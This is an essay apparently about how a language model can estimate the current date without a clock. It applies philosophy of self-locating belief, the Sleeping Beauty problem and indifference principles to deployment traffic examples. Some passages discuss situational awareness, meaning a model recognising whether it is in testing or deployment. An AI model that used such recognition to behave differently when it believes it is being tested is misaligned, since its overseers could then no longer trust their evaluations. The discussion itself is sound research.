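# How a language model should estimate the present date: temporal self-location and the Sleeping Beauty problem

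## Self-locating belief, Sleeping Beauty and how a language model is run

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a large body of writing that ends at some date, releases it some months later, and then offers it to users for a year or more. Suppose a user asks the model "What year is it?" and the prompt doesn't include the date. The model has no clock. It can use its training text to answer many questions about the world up to the date that text ends, but the text doesn't show how much time has passed since.

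According to *Claude Fable 5*, a specification page from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, the training data of Claude Fable 5 runs to January 2026. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026 and will not retire it before June 9, 2027. If a user asks only what year it is, the correct answer is 2026 in August 2026 and 2027 in March 2027. On both occasions the same program receives the same words and starts from the same state, so it gives the answer 2026 the same probability. No fixed answer can be right both times. At best, the model can spread its confidence sensibly over the dates on which someone might be asking.

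*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that models asked directly for the year give one close to the end of their training data, and that a date in the prompt usually shifts the answer. How a model should answer is partly a philosophical question, because uncertainty about the date is uncertainty about one's own position in time. Philosophers call beliefs about one's own position self-locating, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) contrasts them with beliefs about what the world itself is like. Both kinds come in degrees, and a credence is a degree of belief written as a probability between 0 and 1. We can treat the probability a model gives to an answer as its credence without deciding whether the model has beliefs in the way a person does.

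### What a complete description of the world leaves open

In 1977 the philosopher John Perry imagined an amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, who is lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of Rudolf Lingens and a detailed account of the library, but he still does not know who or where he is, because knowing facts about Lingens and about aisle five on floor six is different from knowing that he is that man in that aisle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to knowing how to draw a map of the world without knowing where to put the "you are here" arrow. A language model resembles Lingens in that nearly all its evidence is text.

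Beliefs of this sort matter because people act on them. Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) describes a professor who wants to be on time for a department meeting and correctly believes that it begins at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, and then he gets up and goes. His belief that the meeting starts at noon cannot explain why he moved when he did, because he had held it all along. He moved because he came to believe, as he would put it, that the meeting starts now. Perry argues that replacing "now" with "noon" removes the explanation, unless one also assumes that the professor believes it is noon. A model whose training included the fact that its data ends in January 2026 is in much the same position as the professor before he stands up. That fact alone does not show whether a price or an officeholder in the training text is months or years out of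 date. To judge that, the model also needs some belief about the present date.

*Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Lewis 1979) uses the case of two gods to show that Lingens's problem could remain however much he read. The gods inhabit the same world and know exactly which world it is, so they know every proposition that is true there. (For Lewis, a proposition is a set of possible worlds, and a possible world is a complete way for things to be.) One god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna. The other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would know more than before, even though he already knew every true proposition. Lewis concludes that each god lacks the ability to ascribe to himself a property that only one of them has, such as living on the tallest mountain.

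Lewis considered an objection to this case. Some philosophers hold that there is a second world, exactly like the first in every quality, in which the two gods have traded places. On that view, each god is ignorant of an ordinary fact after all, because he doesn't know which of the two worlds is his. Lewis replied that the case still works if the second world is granted. The god on the tallest mountain could know that he lives in the first world and still not know which of its two mountains he lives on.

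The same gap exists for time. Lewis describes an insomniac who lies awake through the night of February 13 to 14, 1978, wondering what time it is. He knows well enough what kind of world he lives in and who he is, and he knows that he spends that night awake and wondering, but at 3:49 a.m. he does not know that it is 3:49. Lewis argues that the one who wonders is a momentary stage of the man, which he calls a time-slice, and that this slice cannot tell which of the man's slices it is. A complete history of the night would include a slice at 2:10 and a slice at 3:49. If the man's state of mind is the same at both times, nothing in the history shows which one is present. Lewis wrote that an encyclopedia is "none the worse for being neither signpost nor clock", and he did not regard this as a fault in histories.

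Knowledge of the world can still help Lingens if he combines it with what he sees and hears. According to Lewis, Lingens has solved his problem if his reading convinces him that exactly one person in the world is in his perceptual situation, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens in aisle five. Lewis wrote about people, but the same condition applies to a language model, with the text it receives taking the place of perception. Suppose a model had a full record of every occasion on which anyone will ever use it. If only one of those occasions begins with exactly the text it has now received, the model can find the date in the record. But the bare question "What year is it?" arrives on many different days, so even the full record would not be enough to determine the date.

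### The Sleeping Beauty problem

The insomniac is unsure only of the time. A model asked for the date without any context also has no information about what happened after its training text ended or how long its developer will keep it in service. Uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about one's place in it then affect each other. Philosophers have studied this interaction mostly through the Sleeping Beauty problem.

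In the version in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000), researchers put a volunteer, whom later writers call Beauty, to sleep for two days. During that time they briefly wake her once if a fair coin lands Heads and twice if it lands Tails. After each waking they give her a drug that sends her back to sleep and makes her forget the waking. Beauty knows all of this in advance. When she first wakes, how strongly should she believe that the coin landed Heads?

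The question is about Beauty's first waking, but she cannot tell a first waking from a second. If the first waking is on Monday and any second waking is on Tuesday, she is certain on waking only that she is in one of three situations: Heads and Monday, Tails and Monday, or Tails and Tuesday. The two Tails situations belong to the same possible world and differ only in her location within it. Elga notes that a more technical treatment would divide her credence over centred worlds, which are possible worlds with a marked individual and time.

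The two main answers are 1/2 and 1/3. Halfers answer 1/2 because Beauty learns nothing on waking that she did not expect. Thirders answer 1/3 because, if the experiment were repeated many times, only a third of all wakings would follow Heads. Elga defended 1/3.

The puzzle is older than Elga's paper. Arnold Zuboff devised examples of this kind in unpublished work in the 1980s, and Robert Stalnaker, who learned of them from that work, named the problem. In Zuboff's experiment, the subject wakes on every one of a large number of days after one result of the coin toss, but only on one randomly chosen day after the other. In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein included the problem as an example in a paper on decisions by people who forget. Elga reports that they gave reasons for two different answers and did not choose between them. Elga's paper made it a standard problem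 about self-locating belief.

Elga also specified that the drug resets Beauty's beliefs to what they were just before the experiment began. He added that the drug is dispensable, because the puzzle only requires Beauty to believe that the arrangement is as described. Such a reset is fictional for a person, but a language model is ordinarily built to start from the same state each time it is used.

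Few writers have discussed self-locating belief and language models together. Halpern (2018), a computer scientist, comes close in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*. He argues that the difficulties the puzzle raises for updating beliefs come less from forgetting than from asynchrony, the condition of agents that are unsure of the exact time or have no common clock. His argument covers human and computer agents in general. In AI research, *Taken out of context* (2023) proposed a definition of situational awareness in language models that borrows directly from philosophy. On that definition, a model is situationally aware if it knows how developers build, test and deploy models like itself, can recognise which of those stages it is currently in, and holds this knowledge as self-locating knowledge. A model could know every detail of how companies test models and still fail to apply it because it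 doesn't know that it is a model of that type. Estimating the date is a finer question of the same kind as recognising the stage, since deployment is a single stage that can last for years.

### How a language model runs

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how likely the model is to produce each possible continuation of a text. These weights stay fixed after the developer releases the model, so they hold no record of the questions users send it. If the developer trains the model further and releases the result, the new version has different weights and counts as a different model for the purpose of estimating the date.

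The training cutoff, which developers publish, is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists cutoffs from August 2023, for Claude Opus 3, to January 2026, for Claude Fable 5. Models are released after their cutoffs. The gap was between four and five months for Claude Fable 5 and about two months for its successor, which has a cutoff of June 2026 and was released on September 1, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. Training text that ends in January contains no report of a release in June, so a model cannot simply recall its release date from training.

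A run is one use of a model, from a fresh start on some text to the end of its output. The text the model receives is the context. Runs happen one after another over the months of deployment, and also in parallel, because many machines hold copies of the same weights and serve different users at the same time. A single chat usually contains several runs, because the software sends the conversation so far back to the model each time the user writes a new message. The earlier replies are then part of the context, like any other text, and a different model may have written them. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) reproduces a prompt of November 9, 2026 in which the company warns the model that users can switch models during a conversation, so earlier messages that name a different model or a different cutoff may be accurate.

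Nothing passes from one run to the next unless software puts it into the later run's context. Some products do this, and the same prompt lists optional features that search a user's past chats or generate a memory from them. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Claude Fable 5.1 about the layout of its context, and it described blocks of memory notes and past-chat tools that follow the main prompt. Anthropic has not published that text, so this is only the model's own account, but it fits the product settings that Anthropic does describe. In any case, the model receives such notes as more text to read.

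The computation that turns a context into probabilities does not use a clock either. When a model gets today's date by searching the web or running a command, the result is added to its context before it answers. Most products also choose randomly among the more likely continuations, so two runs on the same context can give different answers. This randomness does not depend on the date, so it provides no information about it.

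The date can therefore reach a run only through the context, and some companies deliberately put it there. A system prompt is text that a developer places in the context before the user's first message. Anthropic publishes the main system prompts of its consumer products. Its *System Prompts* (2026), a page with prompts up to April of that year, explains that the prompt provides up-to-date information "such as the current date" at the start of every conversation. The current page, *System prompts*, instead gives the company's current models and products as its example, but the published prompts still contain the date. The November prompt for Claude Opus 5 states that the model's knowledge is reliable up to the end of May 2026. It then instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would when talking to someone from the present, and includes a placeholder there that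 the software replaces with the actual date and time.

Willison, who keeps a public record of changes to these prompts, noticed that the placeholder appears only once in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, a few lines from the end. He attributes this position to caching. A company can save the computation for the start of a context and reuse it across conversations as long as that part does not change, so it makes sense to put the one item that changes constantly near the end.

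The system prompt can also include news from after the model's cutoff. Claude Opus 5 has a cutoff at the end of May 2026, and its prompt includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two other models in June to comply with US export controls and restored it on July 1. Anthropic adds that the model's information about these events comes "only from this notice".

Many runs have no date in the system prompt. Anthropic states that updates to its published prompts do not apply to the Claude API, the interface through which other companies' programs use the model. A developer who builds on that interface writes the system prompt or leaves it out, and may not think to include a date. Anthropic also publishes only one version of each current model's core prompt, the one it uses in some chats with web search turned off. According to Willison, it publishes no prompts for Claude Code, its programming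 tool, or Claude Cowork, its tool for office work. The published prompts are evidence that a large developer thinks it worthwhile to state the date, but we can't tell from them what share of all runs include one.

A model without a date is in something like Beauty's situation, with some large differences.

| | Sleeping Beauty | A language model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Why earlier occasions leave no memory | A drug resets her beliefs | The weights stay fixed and each run starts afresh |
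| Number of occasions | One or two | Unknown, and possibly many millions |
| Timing | One after the other | Many at once, over months or years |
| Knowledge of the arrangement | Complete, apart from the coin and the day | Partial, from what training text reports about earlier models |
| Evidence on each occasion | The same every time | A context that varies and may contain clues to the date |

Beauty has an easier task than a language model because the researchers have told her that the coin is fair and how many times she will wake after each result. People disagree only about how she should reason from these facts. A model has no comparable agreed facts about its deployment history, meaning how many runs take place at each date from release to retirement. It would need credences about that history before it could estimate where in it the present run falls. The counterpart of one of Elga's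 centred worlds is then a deployment history with one run marked as the present one.

### The two questions

Suppose, for illustration, that the bare question reaches Claude Fable 5 exactly once a day, from the day of release through June 8, 2027, the day before its earliest possible retirement. Of the 365 runs, 206 fall in 2026 and 159 in 2027, so 2026 is the right answer in about 56 percent of them. If Anthropic keeps the model in service until the end of 2027 instead, the share drops to 206 out of 571, or 36 percent. It rises again if most users leave for a newer model within a few months of release, because most of the questions then arrive early. The context of the bare question contains none of these dates or usage figures.

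The first question is therefore how to spread credence over the possible dates. One could count every run equally or every day of deployment equally, and the two methods give different answers when use rises or falls over time. When the length and scale of deployment are also unknown, one must choose between halfers and thirders, who disagree about whether a history with more runs deserves more credence simply because it contains more occasions on which a model could be estimating the date.

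The second question is what would make the resulting credences calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated when events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that it rains on about 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain. A model that receives the bare question gives the same probabilities every time, from its first week of service to its last. Testing whether those probabilities are calibrated requires a collection of runs, and someone has to decide which runs to include.

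## Which runs to count and how to weight them

Much of what philosophers have written about Beauty also applies to language models, because a model starts each run afresh, as she does each waking. But unlike Beauty, who knows how her experiment is set up, a model is unsure of both its deployment history and its place in that history. It is easier to start with the case in which the model knows the full history and is unsure only of its place in it.

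A model's situation is more complicated than Beauty's. She wakes at most once a day, so if she learns that the coin landed Tails, it makes no difference whether she counts wakings or days. A model may receive the same question a thousand times on one day and once on another, so counting runs gives those days different weights than counting days does. Once the model has read its context, only runs on that same context are still candidates. If the context starts with "What year is it?", for example, the model can rule out every run that starts with a request to repair a program.

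### Centred worlds for a deployment

Let h be a deployment history and r one of the runs in it. The centred world in which r is the present run is then the pair (h, r). Write n(d) for the number of runs in h that take place at date d and begin with the context the model has received, and N for the total number of such runs at all dates. If the model treats each of them as equally likely to be the present one, its credence in date d, given the history, is

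P(d | h) = n(d) / N.

If there are several possible histories, the model would calculate this share for each, multiply it by its credence in that history, and add up the results. Halfers and thirders disagree about the credences in the histories. The formula above only divides credence within one history.

Treating all runs equally is an assumption. A more general rule gives each run a weight and divides the total weight of the runs at date d by the total weight of all runs. Run-weighting gives every run the same weight. Calendar-weighting gives every day the same weight and splits it among that day's runs, so a run on a busy day counts for less than one on a quiet day. *The Noonday Argument* (Lacki 2021), an astronomer's paper on what people can infer from their place in the universe, uses similar weights. In it, the weights apply to the places where an observer might be, and they change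 as the observer learns more about which place is "here".

### Elga's indifference principle

The best-known argument for equal weights comes from Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). In it, Dr. Evil, safe in a base on the moon, receives a message from enemies he knows never lie. They have made a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, with exactly the same experiences, and they will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now give equal credence to being Dr. Evil and to being the duplicate, and should therefore surrender.

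Elga's general principle is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the individuals at their centres are in states they cannot tell apart. Elga applies this to times as well as to people. O'Leary, a character he takes from Stalnaker, is locked in the trunk of his car. He knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes, he should give each time a credence of 1/2.

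Elga argues that O'Leary shouldn't conclude it is 1:00 just because he remembers no earlier waking, since he knows he would remember none at 2:00 either. The same reasoning applies to a model whose training text stops in January. The text stops there on every run, in the last week of service as much as in the first, so this is no reason to think that the present date is close to January. The models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested tended to give a year near the end of their training data, which is like O'Leary assuming that it is 1:00.

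Elga restricts the principle to a single possible world. He calls it absurd to extend the principle to indistinguishable situations in different worlds, because people would then have to give as much credence to being a brain in a vat as to living their ordinary lives. For a model, the principle therefore determines how to divide credence among identical runs within one history, but not how likely that history is.

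Elga's argument starts with a man named Al, whom researchers duplicate overnight, so that Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Elga then adds a coin toss that has a 10 percent chance of Heads and doesn't affect the duplication, and he makes three claims about what Al should believe on waking.

1. His credence in Heads should be 10 percent.
2. It should still be 10 percent on the assumption that he is Al, because the coin has nothing to do with who he is.
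3. It should also be 10 percent on the assumption that either the coin landed Heads and he is Al, or it landed Tails and he is the duplicate.

Only one set of credences satisfies all three claims. Al must give 5 percent to each of the two Heads possibilities and 45 percent to each of the two Tails possibilities. He is Al in one Heads possibility and one Tails possibility, so his credence that he is Al is 5 plus 45, or 50 percent.

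The argument depends mainly on the third claim, which Elga supports with another case. This time the researchers let only one of the two wake, Al after Heads and the duplicate after Tails. Whoever wakes has exactly the information described in the third claim. Elga argues that this person has learned nothing about the coin, since he knew beforehand that someone would wake in this state however it landed, so his credence in Heads should stay at 10 percent.

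In a version for a model, a developer tosses a coin with a 10 percent chance of Heads, then runs a certain context once, in March if the coin lands Heads and in October if it lands Tails. The context is the same either way, so the model learns nothing about the coin from reading it, and 10 percent seems like the right credence for March. By Elga's reasoning, cases like this one imply that March and October deserve equal credence when both runs take place.

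### Objections to indifference

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, argues that the person who wakes has learned something relevant. He sees certain colours, feels certain aches and has certain passing thoughts, and he doesn't know that these are unrelated to whether he is Al. Bradley (2007), in *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry*, replies that perfect duplicates in identical surroundings would have the same aches and thoughts, so these couldn't favour one possibility over the other. That reply is more convincing for language models than for people, because two runs with the same weights and context produce the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

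Weatherson also points out that some philosophers do not accept that people in indistinguishable states always have the same evidence. Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is what that person knows, and people can know only what is true. Al might then have evidence that his duplicate lacks. Weatherson does not consider this a devastating objection, and Bradley answers that people deciding what to believe have only their internal states to go on. The objection hardly affects a model's estimate, because even if a run in March and a run in October differ in evidence in Williamson's sense, that difference cannot change the output, which depends on the weights and the context.

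Some of the puzzles in Weatherson's paper depend on features that deployments lack. In one, a thousand duplicates sit in cells whose colours change so gradually from one to the next that nobody can tell neighbouring cells apart. Applying Elga's principle to each pair of neighbours in turn would require someone in a bright green cell to consider it equally likely that they are in a red one. Contexts cannot form such a chain, because a context is a sequence of tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes), and two sequences either match exactly or do not.

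Another puzzle involves infinitely many duplicates. A duplicate cannot divide its credence equally among them, because each share would have to be zero and the zeros would not add up to 1. A deployment has a finite number of runs, so equal shares always exist. But Weatherson shows that the problem returns if the number of duplicates is finite but has no upper limit. In his example, a process keeps creating batches of copies until a die lands 6, then tortures the latest batch. Each copy can calculate its risk as 1/6 from the die, or as more than 1/2 from the proportion of all copies that are tortured. A model avoids this problem if it has full knowledge of its history or can put an upper limit on the number of runs.

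Weatherson's main complaint is that indifference treats uncertainty as if it were risk. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel has good reason to assign a particular probability to each slot, while someone wondering about the price of copper in twenty years has no such reason. Weatherson thinks that O'Leary is more like the second person, and that a range of probabilities would represent O'Leary's state better than 1/2. O'Leary could treat 1:00 and 2:00 alike by giving each the range from 0.4 to 0.6, or even from 0 to 1.

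Weatherson and Bradley disagree about cases that combine risk and uncertainty. In Weatherson's example, Mack picks one of six horses by rolling a fair die, and Jane, who knows nothing about horses, hears that he has won. Weatherson thinks Jane should now be uncertain how the die landed, since the result matches the winner of the race. Bradley changes the example so that there are two horses and Mack picks between them with a coin that has a 99 percent chance of choosing Horse 1. When Jane hears that Mack has won, it seems she should be nearly sure that Horse 1 won, and it would be odd for her to lose confidence in how the coin fell. Bradley concludes that uncertainty due to lack of information should give way to known chances.

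This does not fully vindicate Elga. Given his first two claims, the third holds only if Al already gives himself a credence of 1/2, so anyone who doubts the conclusion can consistently reject the third claim. *Against Self-Location* (2024) goes further. It distinguishes pure self-locating credences from superficial ones, to which ordinary rational constraints still apply, and challenges indifference for the pure ones. A model that knows its whole deployment history and is unsure only which of several identical runs it is in would have pure self-locating credences.

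A model can write that the chance is between 40 and 60 percent, but it still has to give each possible next token a single probability. If two runs are identical and each needs a single number, the model has no basis for choosing unequal ones. The objections therefore weaken the claim that rationality requires equal weights more than they weaken the practice of using them. The practice also has support from both sides of the Sleeping Beauty dispute, since Elga is a thirder and Bradley is a halfer.

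Elga is uncomfortable with one consequence of his principle. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each in a state matching his own and each facing torture if it *did* surrender. His enemies could respond with thousands of their own brains, and he with millions, in what Elga calls a "brain race". Repeated runs could similarly shift a model's estimate of the date. If a context ordinarily occurs 300 times over two years, and someone runs it another 700 times in one week, that week contains 70 percent of all its occurrences. On Elga's principle, a model with the full history should be 70 percent confident that it is running in that week, even in a run for an ordinary user a year earlier.

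### A deployment with known traffic

Suppose a model is in service for 24 months and its traffic is known. Runs that ask the bare question number 10 units a month for the first six months after release, 30 a month for the next six, and 5 a month in the second year, where a unit could be a million runs. These figures are invented, but a model could plausibly gain users and then lose them to a successor.

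| | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–24 | Mean time since release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units of traffic | 60 | 180 | 60 | |
| Run-weighted share | 20% | 60% | 20% | 9.6 months |
| Calendar-weighted share | 25% | 25% | 50% | 12 months |

The means assume that traffic is even within each period, so the average run comes 3 months after release in the first period, 9 months in the second and 18 months in the third. Adding the time between the training cutoff and release gives the means measured from the cutoff. If that gap is five months, the run-weighted mean is 14.6 months after the cutoff.

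The choice of weights also changes the probability of each year. Suppose the model's training text ends in January and the model is released on July 1 of the same year. If we count runs, 20 percent fall in the year of release, 70 percent in the following year and 10 percent in the year after that. If we count days, the shares are 25, 50 and 25 percent. Either way, the best single guess is the calendar year after the cutoff. A model that always gave the cutoff year would be right in only 20 percent of its runs.

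Calendar-weighting conflicts with Elga's principle in this example. It divides 25 percent of the credence among the 180 units in months 7 to 12 and 50 percent among the 60 units of the second year, so a run in the second year gets six times the credence of an identical run in the busy period, though nothing in either run could justify the difference. Calendar-weighting gives the right answer only when the context arrives at a steady rate, for example when a program sends the same prompt every morning. It might also serve as a rough guess when a model has the start and end dates of its deployment but no information about its traffic.

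The two standard principles for reasoning about one's own existence agree here. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one reasons as if one were a random member of a reference class, the set of observers (here, runs) that one might have been. A random run from this history has a 60 percent chance of falling in months 7 to 12. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers in one's situation exist, so one multiplies the credence in each history by its number of runs. With only one history, the factor of 300 cancels out when one rescales the credences to add up to 1, and the shares remain 20, 60 and 20 percent. The assumptions can give different results only when the history is uncertain.

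Real deployments may have much longer tails than this one. Anthropic's list of training cutoffs includes both Claude Opus 3, with data up to August 2023, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, so Opus 3 was still listed at least 33 months after its cutoff. The list does not show how many people were using it, and traffic that late may well be light.

Periods of light traffic affect the calendar-weighted mean far more than the run-weighted mean. Adding a third year to the example, with 1 unit of traffic a month, adds 12 units to the original 300 and raises the run-weighted mean from 9.6 months to 10.4. It raises the calendar-weighted mean from 12 months to 18. A model that spreads its credence evenly over the days until its retirement will therefore place the typical question too late if its developer keeps old models available for a few users.

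### What counts as one occasion

So far each use of the model has counted once. But a conversation can contain many replies, and each reply many tokens. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, points out that a separate computation produces each token. A company could pause the process for a week after any token, between two turns of a conversation, or in principle halfway through computing a token, without affecting the output. A run therefore has no natural duration in clock time that could serve as its weight.

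Philosophers met the same difficulty when they moved from counting people to counting parts of people's lives. In his chapter *Observation Selection Theory*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one should reason as if one's present observer-moment, a brief segment of an observer's existence, were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. He illustrates this with Mr. Amnesiac, who spends two hours in Room 1 and one hour in Room 2 and cannot remember how long he has been in either. At every point, he should have a credence of 2/3 that he is in Room 1. This holds whether one divides his time into five-second or five-minute observer-moments, because Room 1 contains twice as many as Room 2 in both cases.

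Bostrom suggests that observer-moments should be equal in subjective time, meaning the amount of thinking and experience that takes place, not how long the interval seems. If two computers ran similar minds, the faster one would produce more observer-moments per second. A week without computation would add none, which fits Shanahan's point about pauses. For a language model, the nearest measure of subjective time would be the number of tokens.

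Dividing every run into smaller units changes the shares if later runs are longer, but not if all runs are the same length. Suppose the traffic figures in the example count conversations, and people use the model for longer tasks as time passes. Conversations average 2 replies in the first six months, 3 in the next six and 4 in the second year. Replies average 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens in the same periods.

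| What counts once | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–24 | Mean time since release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A conversation | 20% | 60% | 20% | 9.6 months |
| A reply | 13% | 60% | 27% | 10.6 months |
| A token | 6% | 50% | 44% | 12.7 months |
| A day | 25% | 25% | 50% | 12 months |

The second year's share more than doubles from the first row to the third, although the number of conversations is the same. If we instead treat the whole model as one long-lived observer and divide its period of service into equal stretches of clock time, as with Mr. Amnesiac, we get the calendar-weighted row at the bottom.

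The choice between counting conversations, replies or tokens matters less once the model takes its whole context into account. Each new token follows a slightly longer text than the one before, so a model that has just read "What year is it?" and is about to write its first word can rule out all later positions, such as the 900th token of a long report. Exactly one position remains in each conversation that opens with the question, so counting conversations, replies or tokens gives the same shares. If the question comes later in a conversation, the candidates are the runs that have reached exactly the same text.

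The unit does matter for an estimate that ignores most of the context, such as a default distribution over dates that a developer might want for all kinds of work. The developer could reasonably count the points at which a run needs the date, and a long task may contain dozens of them. Bostrom raises a similar idea in a footnote, asking whether the reference class might include only the moments that people spend on the problem in question.

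### Identical runs in parallel and the meaning of "I"

Two users can send the same question at the same second, so two copies of the model can process identical contexts at once. Under Elga's principle, these are two centred worlds, because a centred world specifies an individual as well as a time. Bostrom likewise treats observer-moments the same whether they belong to one person or two. If one person spends two hours in Room 1 while another spends one hour in the other room, and neither can tell which room they are in, each should still give Room 1 a credence of 2/3.

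It is simpler to count each run separately, even when identical runs happen at the same time, since each user receives an answer that can be right or wrong. If identical simultaneous runs counted as a single observer, the right credence in a date would depend on whether the company's machines happened to process requests together or in a queue. Suppose the bare question is so popular that at least one run on it is in progress at every moment of the deployment. Merging simultaneous runs would leave one observer at each moment, and the credences would become calendar-weighted. For a rarer question, whose runs never overlap, merging would change nothing and the credences would stay run-weighted.

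Recent writing on AI and personal identity offers several candidates for what a model's "I" refers to. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a commentary on the philosopher David Chalmers, lists the four he considers: the model, the hardware that serves it, a virtual instance spread over several machines, and a thread that links the successive computations of a conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) treats each running instance as a separate subject but says that instances that share information might form a larger whole.

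Asking the models does not settle which runs to count. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, told five open-weight models that an identical deployment existed elsewhere and asked whether it was the model itself. Fewer than 1 percent of answers were yes. They then trained versions of the models on short dialogues that identified "I" with the weights, the running process, the model family, a goal or a set of preferences. Versions trained to identify with their weights said yes 70 percent of the time, and versions trained to identify with the running process never did. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) likewise found that models' self-descriptions after training followed the framing of the question, so that one system both asserted and denied that it was conscious within minutes.

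Estimating the date does not require choosing among these candidates. If "I" refers to the model's weights, the answer to "When do I exist?" is every day of the deployment, but the user still wants to know the date of the current conversation. Similarly, the professor in Perry's example needed to know that it was noon to get to his meeting, but he did not need a theory of personal identity. It is therefore natural to count the occasions when the question of the date comes up, whatever "I" refers to.

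### Tests, training and other models

People other than users also run a model. Its developer tests it before release, outside researchers test it afterwards, and thieves may run stolen copies. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, use the term "self-indication uncertainty" for an AI system's uncertainty about which of its copies it is, when some are in test environments, some in deployment and some in environments corrupted by hackers. They compare it to a person who wakes up unsure whether she is still dreaming. The self-indication assumption, despite its similar name, is one rule for reasoning under this uncertainty.

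The two are connected through work on forgetful agents. Critch and Krueger cite a result from Piccione and Rubinstein's 1997 paper about an agent that carries no information from one step to the next. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor later restated the result. We can treat each loss of memory as creating a new agent that has the same goals and thinks it is equally likely to be any of these agents. Any solution to the original problem is then an equilibrium among the new agents, meaning that none of them could do better by changing only its own choice. This is another reason to count each run separately, since all memory is lost when a run ends unless software saves something.

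If a test uses exactly the same context as an ordinary conversation, the model cannot rule out that it is being tested, so the test runs belong in the calculation. They tend to make the estimate earlier. Suppose the developer in the traffic example sends the bare question in 40 units of test traffic during the two months before release. Almost 12 percent of all runs on the question then happen before release, and the mean falls from 9.6 months after release to 8.4. A developer choosing a default answer for its customers might leave these runs out, because a wrong date in a test harms nobody, but that reason doesn't apply to the model's credences. No special rule is needed to exclude test runs whose context identifies them as tests.

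Training is harder to classify because the model's parameters change throughout it. An early training episode involves a system quite unlike the final model, while an episode in the last hour involves one that is almost the same. Critch and Krueger note that people can make copies of an AI system with only minor variations, and that a yes-or-no concept of identity may not suit such cases. One alternative is to give each run a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose that in the second year the developer also serves a compressed version of the model, which receives the bare question in 100 units of traffic. If each of its runs counts as half a run, the second year's share rises from 20 to 31 percent. However, nothing in the literature determines what this weight should be, and a different choice would give a different date.

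Counting runs on other contexts doesn't change the estimate as long as the history is known. Suppose that 300 million runs receive the bare question and 30 billion receive something else. Given that a run received the bare question, the chance that it falls in months 7 to 12 is 180 million out of 300 million, or 60 percent. The 30 billion other runs don't enter the calculation. Adding every run of every other AI system, or every moment of every human life, would still give 60 percent. Bostrom observes more generally that the definition of the reference class seems to matter only when the number of observers depends on which hypothesis is true.

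In his example of a case where it does matter, a machine tosses a fair coin. After Heads it creates two people, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. After Tails it creates only the one with a black beard. They spend an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on, so there are four observer-moments after Heads and two after Tails. Suppose someone sees in a mirror that his beard is black. If all the observer-moments belong to one reference class, the chance of being at such a moment is 1/4 after Heads and 1/2 after Tails, so his credence in Heads should be 1/3. If his reference class contains only moments at which someone knows that he has a black beard, the chance is 1 in both cases and his credence should be 1/2. Bostrom argues that observers with different information may use different reference classes, which would permit a credence of 1/2.

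Philosophers disagree about how wide the reference class should be. Lacki reports proposals ranging from all possible sentient beings to only people exactly identical to oneself. He objects to combining the self-sampling assumption with a wide class, because a hypothesis then becomes less likely with every observer unlike oneself that it adds. Applied consistently, this reasoning would favour the hypothesis that nobody else exists. A model that reasoned this way with a class of all AI systems would have to doubt reports that other systems are in heavy use.

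The narrowest class, which contains only runs on exactly the same context, has the opposite fault of ignoring evidence. If a context makes up a tenth of all runs in one possible deployment history and one run in a billion in another, reading it looks like strong evidence for the first history. But every run in the narrowest class has that context in both histories, so reading it is no evidence for either. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom argues against the narrowest class and raises the possibility that the choice of class is partly subjective.

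A model can use evidence about other models without counting their runs. If earlier models from the same company stayed in service for two or three years, that is ordinary evidence about how long this one will last. The model need not suppose that the present run might be one of theirs. Its training text usually shows otherwise, because a model with data up to 2026 can describe events too recent for a model with data up to 2023.

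## When the length and scale of deployment are unknown

When a model knows its deployment history, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) give the same answer about the date. In practice, the model has to divide its credence among several possible histories, and if some of them contain more runs than others, the two assumptions give different answers.

Suppose a developer will keep a model in service for either 12 months (Short) or 36 months (Long). Users ask "What year is it?", with no other context, equally often in every month. Before the model considers its own position in time, its evidence favours neither history, so it gives each a credence of 1/2. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

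### Three sets of credences

Take SSA first, with the model's own runs as the reference class. SSA does not treat the existence of more runs as evidence, so Short and Long keep their credences of 1/2. All of the runs in Short fall in the first 12 months, but only a third of those in Long do. The credence that the present run falls in the first 12 months is therefore

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

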